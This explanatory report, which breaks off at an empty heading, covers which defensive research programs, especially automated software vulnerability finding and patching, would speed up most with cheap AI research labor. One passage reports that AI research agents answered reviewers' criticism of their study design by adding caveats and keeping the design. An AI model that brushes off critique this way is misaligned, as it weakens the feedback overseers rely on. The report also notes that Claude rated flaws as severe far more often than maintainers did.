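# Defensive research programs that would gain most from cheap automated research

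## What cheap automated research is and which defenses it could serve

Automated research is the use of AI systems to carry out research tasks, such as reading papers, writing code, proving theorems and designing or analyzing experiments, with little human work per task. Until recently these tasks needed trained people, who are scarce and expensive, and many efforts to protect society have moved slowly for lack of them. A defensive program is a research effort whose main product makes attacks, accidents or outbreaks less likely or less harmful. Examples include finding flaws in widely used software and developing vaccines against likely pandemic viruses. Cheap automated research would speed up some of these programs a great deal and others hardly at all, depending on what limits each one now.

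Most measurements of automated research come from the development of AI itself. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines "AI R&D automation" as any use of AI that accelerates the scientific and engineering work of improving AI systems. AI companies often use new models for this work before releasing them, and they keep records that can be used to measure the effect. The available figures therefore come from a field unusually well supplied with models and data, and a vaccine laboratory or a water utility should expect smaller gains, at least for now.

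### How far automated research has come

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, dates the 1% to March, which would make the rise steeper. None of the work had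 reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents and used its own Claude models to rate Claude's work. The index doesn't measure how much faster the research now goes.

The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can be given a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days, while people keep directing the work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes, as judged by an automatic classifier, still involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up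 a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026, drawing on 11 weeks of access to confidential research, interviews and data from unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages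 of model training.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Staff estimates are also much higher than the benchmark figure of 1.9. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The baselines differ (no AI at all for the 12, the pace before October 2025 for the 1.9), and people may well overrate their own gains. But one would also expect such a gap if AI speeds up some steps of a job and leaves others as slow as before.

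Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a stronger conclusion from it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The benchmark figure alone is consistent with either view because its interval is so wide.

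None of this settles whether an agent can take a research question from start to finish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public at the time, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables have shifted away from what the model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU time and open web access. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's manuscript as they would a conference submission.

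The agents did all of the engineering. They debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished manuscripts. People stepped in only for logistics, a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer prose. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who had answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

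The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They began with hypotheses close to those in the original papers, tested them on small or hand-picked data and dropped them after weak negative results. One planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the study's design, the agents added caveats and kept the design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. Although two papers are a very small sample and the graders knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, the scores were not borderline. The team plans to repeat the test on stronger models that have come out since.

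Agents do far better on tasks where results can be checked quickly and reliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Kirgis and colleagues list several more cases, including agents that beat human experts at optimizing small language models against a fixed score. They also asked whether AI reviewers could provide a similar check for open-ended work, which lacks one. The reviewing agent found many of the faults that human experts found and never accepted a draft, but both manuscripts were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent judges well or rejects everything.

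Working scientists seem to use AI along similar lines. Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the results in *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the chat sessions, compared with 27.6% of researchers' working time. Data collection made up 11.5% of sessions and 28.6% of working time, and generating ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% and 7.1%. Computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians used Claude more than their numbers would predict, while use was lower in health and in the physical sciences that need a laboratory. The figures show what scientists choose to hand over, which may lag behind what the models could do. They suggest that AI will speed up defensive software programs sooner than defensive programs whose slow step is gathering samples.

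### Putting protection ahead of danger

The idea of directing such labor at protective work goes back more than twenty years. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development". He doubted that societies could permanently hold back a feasible and useful technology, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that reduce risk. A 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for funders and governments. It describes three kinds of technology worth advancing early: safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do; and substitutes, which deliver the same benefit at lower risk. A year later Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder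 of the Ethereum blockchain, presented a more popular version of the idea in his essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", in which the d stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. He favored technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, in the physical world, in biology and online, without giving more power to a central authority.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay for the nonprofit research group Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the argument to AI applications. They expect markets to produce most valuable applications soon after these become feasible, so nobody can bring one forward by decades. But markets take time and neglect some applications. Deliberate effort may speed up the most obviously lucrative or fashionable applications by a few weeks or months, and those that are hard to envision or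 have weak commercial incentives by many months or even years.

They argue that such small gains matter because AI is advancing quickly. Capabilities can change a lot in a few months, so a modest speedup can reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and its remedy arrive. Suppose that AI able to help design a dangerous virus would arrive in March, and a screening system able to catch orders for the virus's genetic parts would arrive in June. Speeding up the screening system by four months would bring it to February, before the threat. If the gap were two years, the same speedup would shorten the exposure, but the threat would still arrive first.

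The argument is strongest where the danger and the remedy are separate technologies. In software security they are often the same, since a tool that finds flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker. Neither can then be developed before the other, so the outcome depends on who uses the tool first and whether the fixes reach the machines at risk.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name four ways to bring an application forward. The first is to curate specialized datasets and build tests that grade performance on a task, which allow fast automated learning and give developers a target. The second is to build scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. This can be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, provided the boost falls in a critical period. The third is for decision-makers to shape how compute is allocated, since compute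 will increasingly set the pace in each field as research becomes automated. The fourth is to remove barriers unrelated to AI, for instance by improving an interface, earning users' trust in a tool or preparing an institution to adopt it. Kirgis and colleagues' results lend some support to the emphasis on tests, because their agents lacked a dependable signal that an approach had failed and that it was time to start again.

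This work could speed up AI in general, including its dangers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt address this worry in an appendix. Their main argument is that money and talent are pouring into AI anyway, and the applications with the most room for acceleration are those that receive little of either. Improving interfaces, trust and institutional readiness adds little to what the underlying models can do. There is also a practical advantage, since a single group can often speed up a protective application without asking anybody, while slowing dangerous ones may need broad consensus. The worry is stronger for tools that automate research itself. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Likewise, a tool built to automate safety research can also be used to advance AI in general.

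### The programs, and why they compete

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's list of promising applications includes forecasting and negotiation tools. The seven families of defensive programs covered here fall under what they call risk-targeted applications.

Software security researchers look for flaws in existing programs and write patches to fix them. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification of what it must do. Developers also rewrite old code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent programs from misusing memory. In public health, biosurveillance continuously collects and analyzes samples or health data to detect outbreaks early. Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests that people use against a known disease. Interpretability research explains an AI model's behavior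 from its internal workings, which may help developers catch dangerous tendencies that ordinary testing misses. Engineers also work to make power, water and industrial systems harder to disrupt and quicker to restore.

Even if research labor became cheap, defensive programs would still need to be ranked, because they compete with other work for scarce compute. The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent usage, now uses more than $600 of model time a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. Freed compute is also quickly put to other uses. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the compute going to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

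At Anthropic, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the portion used for research done by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, according to The Business Times, because it counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Defenders outside the companies are at a further disadvantage because the models behind the acceleration that METR measured are unreleased, and open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, arrive even later.

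Expert attention is the other scarce input, and cheap automated labor can make the shortage worse. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kirgis and colleagues ran into the same limit and could study only two papers, because in-depth grading took specialists days. Every program on the list will produce more candidate results, whether suspected flaws, drug designs or explanations of a model's behavior, and somebody has to decide which of them to trust. A handful of experts can oversee a great deal of automated work if machines can do most of that checking, but results that only a specialist can judge will have to wait for review.

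## How to tell whether a program is limited by research labor

A program is labor-limited if it would move much faster with many more skilled researchers and nothing else changed. Almost any program could use more staff, so the useful question is how much faster it would go. A rough calculation gives a first answer. Divide the time a project takes, from start to finish, into the part that research labor fills and the part that everything else fills, such as waiting for samples, machines or permits. If labor takes a share s of the time, and automation makes that part k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

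1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. For example, automation might make research labor 50 times as fast in a project that takes 100 weeks. If labor takes up 90 of those weeks (s = 0.9), it shrinks to 1.8 weeks. The other 10 weeks don't change, so the project takes 11.8 weeks, which is about 8.5 times as fast. If labor takes up only 20 weeks (s = 0.2), it shrinks to 0.4 weeks, but the project still takes 80.4 weeks, which is about 1.2 times as fast.

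Better AI would hardly help the second project, because even instant research labor would speed it up by a factor of only 1.25. In the first project, making research labor 500 times faster instead of 50 times faster raises the overall speed-up from 8.5 to 9.8. Keeping labor at 50 times faster and halving the ten weeks of other work would raise it to 14.7. Once research labor is cheap, money may therefore be best spent on speeding up a step that involves no research.

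The formula is crude because it ignores that steps often overlap, as when a team fills in a permit application while an experiment runs. It also assumes a fixed division of time, but people rearrange their work when one part of it starts to take less time.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for that rearrangement. He treats research as a large set of tasks and imagines a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to improve some outcome as fast as possible. The outcome can be as narrow as finding one protein's structure or as broad as longer life. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

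Three quantities then determine how much AI helps: γ, the share of tasks that machines can do; M, machines' average productivity at those tasks; and θ, which sets how much the weakest tasks hold back the result. At θ = 1 there are no bottlenecks, so strong performance on one task makes up for weak performance on another. At θ = −1 the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. If two equally weighted tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, their harmonic mean never passes 2.

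Jones derives the rate of progress when the laboratory spends its budget as well as it can:

rate of progress = A × D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here D is the budget, μ the price of machines, w the wage and H the productivity of people. A covers everything else, including how hard further progress has become. The expression in square brackets averages the cost of a unit of work done by machines (μ/M) and the cost of one done by people (w/H). Better AI lowers only the first cost.

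Suppose now that machines take a share m of the budget and become k times as productive. The rate of progress rises by

(1 − m + m × k^(−b))^(−1/b)

With the strongest possible bottlenecks, b equals 1 and the result is the simple formula, with shares of money in place of shares of time. The gains are larger when θ = −1. Jones sets m at one third, because labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics. With these values, infinitely productive machines would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25, compared with 1.5 under the simple formula. The laboratory gains a factor of 1.5 because machine tasks no longer hold back the result, and another 1.5 because it can move the money once spent on them to the remaining tasks. Another economist, Chad Jones, finds that automating all cognitive labor, roughly a third of GDP, would also multiply the output of the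 whole economy by only 1.5, in a calculation cited by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) in *AI in Science*.

Even 2.25 is an overestimate, because AI will not improve every machine. If it transforms half of the non-labor tasks and leaves the telescopes, buildings and chemicals unchanged, the gain falls to 1.44.

Jones also gives a precise meaning to "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the model, this is the percentage by which progress speeds up when machine productivity rises by 1%, and it equals m, the machines' share of spending. At today's shares, it is about a third of a percent. The return shrinks as machines improve, because they then take up less of the budget.

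AI speeds up progress much more when it takes over tasks that people now do. Under the same assumptions, if machine productivity were unlimited, automating a quarter of today's human tasks would multiply the rate of progress by at most 4, and automating 90% would multiply it by at most 225. Even with unlimited machine productivity, a tenfold acceleration would require automating about half of those tasks.

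Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work, might speed up only modestly even with superintelligent machines. He points out that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, vastly improved one important task without speeding up drug design as a whole very much. Similarly, a computer can now run in a minute a regression that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics has not improved to match.

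These placements are judgments, because Jones did not measure the task shares of any field. His value for θ has firmer support. An earlier study that he co-wrote estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median near −1. But that study compared teams of different people, so it is an assumption that machines and people combine in the same way.

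### How far labor can replace other inputs

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, the elasticity is the percentage by which laboratories increase the computing they use per researcher. At zero, laboratories use the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra computing. Between zero and 1, extra researchers raise output, but only up to a ceiling if computing stays fixed. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computing.

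The best-known attempt to apply this to automated research concerns AI itself. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much faster AI software could improve if the supply of AI researchers became unlimited while computing power stayed the same. He uses the same kind of parameter as Jones's θ but calls it ρ, and he assumes that labor and computing matter equally at the start. The ceiling is then 2 raised to the power −1/ρ, and it is extremely sensitive to ρ:

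| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

If ρ is −0.2, AI research could go at most about 30 times as fast as now, no matter how many researchers there were or how good they were. Epoch AI had used an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which would cap the speed-up at about 6. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so 30 is near the bottom of the range he finds plausible.

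Davidson mainly objects to borrowing the number from factories. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of having smarter or faster ones. AI laboratories, unlike factories, can learn from smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, and improve their algorithms so that each experiment needs less computing power. Davidson adds that AI researchers he has talked to can list enough such improvements to make a ceiling below 10 implausible. This argument is weaker because it rests on their guesses about a situation nobody has seen.

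One commenter on the post objected to the model itself. Computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labor by three or four at most. If the two were such poor substitutes, labor should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and it has not. Davidson agreed that this was a strong point against the simple model, but thought it was weaker against a version that counts experiments near the size of the largest models, because the number of those a company can afford has hardly grown.

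That distinction changes the result of the one direct estimate from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Without further adjustment, these data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labor could easily replace computing. But the largest models also grew, and the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, the estimate dropped to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor cannot replace such experiments at all.

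The data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and, lacking better figures, assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

Tadepalli's more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central value of 0.61 and a range of 0 to 0.83. The top of his range is the bottom of Davidson's. The two measure somewhat different things, because Tadepalli leaves out the computing that experiments need and asks how far AI labor can replace human labor. In his model, the tasks that only people can do limit total output. At his central value, unlimited AI labor yields about 6 times the output of the human researchers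 alone if AI can do half of the research tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%.

Nobody in this dispute has estimated the elasticity for a defensive program, and comparison with AI research probably makes these programs look easier to speed up with more research labor than they are. A vaccine developer cannot run a clinical trial on a thousandth of the usual number of volunteers and extrapolate from the result. Examining a program's steps one by one is safer than ranking programs by an elasticity that economists can't agree on even for the field with the most data.

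### Work that cannot be split up

The simple formula takes k as given, but an unlimited supply of researchers doesn't make k unlimited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, observes that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, while two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

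Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds, each of which depends on the last. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first. AI research also has serial steps, since parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

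AI agents may coordinate better than people do, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Tadepalli similarly criticizes standard models of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

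In the 100-week example with 90 weeks of labor, suppose successive rounds of testing keep the labor from shrinking below 9 weeks. Then k is 10 however many agents are available, and the project speeds up 5.3 times instead of 8.5. Having to work in sequence greatly limits the speedup for a task like adjusting a vaccine dose after each round of results, but has little effect on searching ten thousand separate programs for flaws, because no search has to wait for another. Copies of one model may still all overlook the same flaw. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time.

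### Results that are expensive to check

The formula also leaves out a second limit, the work of checking whether results are right. Suppose that one in a hundred of an agent's results is correct. If a computer can test each one in a minute, it finds the correct one in under two hours, and nobody has to review the rest. If a specialist needs a day for each, every correct result takes about a hundred days of expert time, and faster agents only make the queue longer. Fast, reliable tests avoid this problem. Examples include a reproducible crash or a program that verifies proofs. The amount of work needed to check results varies enormously, even within software.

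This may explain why AI became good at security research before it became good at AI research. In 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, but was not close to replacing its own research scientists and engineers.

A security researcher with access to a program's code works out what the program is supposed to guarantee, traces the parts that look suspicious, and tries to make something go wrong. Much of the skill lies in choosing where to look, because a person doesn't have time to trace everything. A model that is worse at choosing can compensate by tracing far more code, and it loses little time on a wrong guess because the attack either works or it doesn't. Testing an idea for improving a language model, by contrast, requires a training run, and even a small run takes much longer than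 confirming most security flaws. Poor guesses therefore waste more time, and good judgment about what to try matters more.

If this explanation is right, the same divide should appear within AI research, and it does. Agents do well on tasks with a fixed score but failed on the open questions Kirgis and colleagues gave them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, where results are easy to check, than with designing new architectures, though this is a prediction and they have no data on it.

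But Anthropic's comparison is uneven, because it compared the model with people on one task in security and on a whole job in AI research. Security engineers also design systems, decide which risks to accept and persuade others to install fixes, and they can't judge that work by whether a program crashes. Had Anthropic asked whether the model could replace a senior security engineer, the answer might also have been no. Anthropic's staff may also see the difficulties of their own field more clearly than those of other fields. So the claim that AI automated security first holds only for finding and exploiting flaws. That fits the explanation, because results in this part of the job are easy to check.

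A check helps only if the agent acts on it, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not change course when AI reviewers criticized them. The lack of an easy check may delay automation more than prevent it, given how fast Claude's share of the research at Anthropic has grown.

### Four questions for each program

These limits suggest four questions to ask of any defensive program.

1. How much of the time is research labor? The answer depends on the calendar more than on the payroll. A laboratory can spend most of its money on salaries while its staff wait for cultures to grow. It also matters whether many workers could do the labor at once.
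2. Do the results have a cheap check? If they do, agents can try many things and discard the failures. Otherwise the program can go only as fast as its experts can review the results. A check may also cover only part of the claim: a crash proves that a flaw exists but says nothing about whether a proposed fix is sound.
3. Which physical or legal steps remain? Someone may still have to collect samples, manufacture doses, replace equipment or obtain a license, and clinical trials can take years. These are the 10 weeks or the 80 weeks in the worked example, and they set the ceiling on the speed-up.
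4. Who must adopt the result? A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it, and a utility has to agree to change a control system that already works. The speed-up formula covers the research alone, so a program can score well on the first three questions and still protect nobody for years.

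## Finding and fixing flaws in existing software

Most programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read private data or take over the machine. NSS, a cryptography library that the Firefox browser uses, had a simple one. When two computers open an encrypted connection, they agree on a list of optional extensions. NSS reserved memory for 22 extensions although 23 existed, so a connection that used them all wrote past the end of that memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to make a program run their own instructions. Claude found the mistake, and Anthropic (2026) lists it as high severity among the flaws it has disclosed.

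Automated research is well suited to finding flaws like this one, since agents can work on many programs at once and a crash confirms a suspected flaw. But getting from a suspected flaw to a fix that the project has accepted takes several more steps, and automation has lowered the cost of some of them far more than others.

### From a suspicion to an accepted fix

To find a flaw, a researcher or an AI agent reads the code for suspicious passages or feeds the program malformed input until something breaks, a technique called fuzzing. Preparing a good fuzzing campaign for one program used to take skilled researchers weeks. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber built one for the compression library zlib in a day.

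After a scan finds candidate flaws, the next step is to reproduce each one, usually by writing an input that triggers it every time. Agents now do much of this work too. Microsoft's MDASH system uses separate agents for scanning, debate, validation, removing duplicates and exploitation, according to InfoQ (2026). Microsoft reports that MDASH found 96% of the known past flaws in one Windows component and all of them in another, though these flaws may have been in the underlying models' training data.

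Duplicate reports of flaws are hard to remove. Ten different crashes can have one cause, and two teams that run the same model over the same code will often report the same flaw. Software can compare reports on a single list, but researchers usually report flaws privately so that attackers don't learn of them before a fix exists. As a result, no team can see what the others have already reported.

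Judging a flaw's severity requires knowing how people use the program. An overflow that only an administrator can trigger matters much less than one that any visitor to a website can trigger, and a project may have decided not to defend against certain attacks. Models can judge severity cheaply, but not very well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

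Writing a patch now costs a few dollars. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an average of $2.11 per attempt with one leading model and $2.81 with another, including an automatic check. A computer can rerun the crashing input and the project's own tests in minutes, but passing both doesn't prove that the patch has closed every route to the flaw or left ordinary users unaffected. In NSS, for example, a patch that refused every connection with 23 extensions would stop the crash but also block legitimate connections.

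Finally, a maintainer, often a volunteer, reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. Projects that support older versions also have to adapt the fix to each of them. Trail of Bits says using OpenAI's coding agent has cut this job from days to hours per fix, with people still reviewing the result.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year public competition called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether machines could find and patch software flaws without human help. It ended in August 2025 with a final among seven teams. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs totaling 54 million lines of code.

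The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so early accounts report lower percentages. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six unplanted flaws they found in C programs, where memory errors like the one in NSS are common.

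DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these as a successful task. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. One system working alone would cost less per patch, because the teams were all searching the same programs. A fix probably costs somewhere between $152 and $8,300, not counting the cost of the people who built the systems.

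Models have improved since the competition. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, tested the coding agent Claude Code with an early 2025 model on the same 63 flaws and got 33 correct patches. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, which won the competition, repeated the test with newer agents, and the best produced about 45 correct patches. The share of patches found correct on inspection rose from about 62% to about 80%. The team ran each setup only once because it had to check the patches by hand, and the newer models may have been exposed to some of the competition material, which DARPA planned to publish.

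### Three pipelines in 2026

Competition organizers know where the planted flaws are, but several companies have since used similar systems to search software in everyday use, where the locations of flaws are unknown. The largest of these efforts is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026. Through it, Anthropic offers its strongest models to outside security researchers. The company also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals.

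On November 2, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and the firms had sent 1,862 of these to maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the outside check, in some cases because a project had asked for everything at once. Of these 5,087 reports, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and released fixes for 629, which is 12% of the reports and 1.7% of the candidates.

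The firms' 94% confirmation rate is less impressive than it sounds because it includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes, using Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), he found 217 fixes, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the ledger's 7,349 entries in early November. The ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes since his September analysis.

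The dashboard and the ledger already differed in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. One likely reason is that the ledger reveals a finding's details only after its disclosure period ends, while the dashboard includes every fix that Anthropic knows of. Public records can also miss fixes because some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions by the time of publication. Its notes explain that its totals of reports fell in November because it had found many duplicates and stopped counting them, but they don't explain the gap between 217 and 629. The true number of fixes is probably closer to 629, but outsiders can verify only 217.

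By Anthropic's own count, fixes come in far more slowly than candidate vulnerabilities. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May 22 figures of 1,596 reports and 97 fixes to a security mailing list. Anthropic had 23,019 candidates at that time, according to VulnCheck. Over the following 164 days, Anthropic gained about 91 candidates each day, while maintainers received about 21 reports and released about 3 fixes. At this pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the reports they already have, though fixes naturally lag behind reports and some reports will never lead to one.

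Patch the Planet, a joint program of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, gives maintainers a proposed patch as well as a report. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to search for flaws, then reproduce the findings, remove duplicates and test the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had merged 37 patches. By October 25, the program had 1,995 findings in 68 projects, with 679 patches written and 466 accepted, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). Four days later, Trail of Bits' dashboard showed 2,036 findings and the same numbers of patches written and accepted.

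Maintainers have merged 69% of the patches. Only 213 patches are waiting for a decision, while 1,357 findings have no patch yet, so most of the remaining work falls to the engineers. Some of those findings will never need a patch, because the total includes reports that the engineers closed during triage. Some findings are also less serious than others. Dozens, for example, describe malformed network traffic that stops a capture in Scapy, a tool for analyzing network traffic.

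GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, ran a smaller pilot with far stricter filtering. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the two companies narrowed 9,791 raw findings from MDASH to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or about one report per hundred findings. Maintainers have fixed 55 of the 99. The pilot also drew on DARPA's competition, since several members of Team Atlanta had joined the Microsoft team behind MDASH (Microsoft, 2026).

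| Pipeline | Raw findings | Reports | Accepted fixes | Fixes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12 |
| Patch the Planet, October 29 | — | 2,036 | 466 | 23 |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, November | 9,791 | 99 | 55 | 56 |

In the table, maintainers seem to fix a larger share of the reports they receive when someone has checked the reports carefully first. This isn't proof, because the pipelines cover different projects, count reports differently and have run for different lengths of time. A pilot with six projects can also give each one attention that would be hard to extend to the 680 projects in Glasswing.

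### How good the patches are

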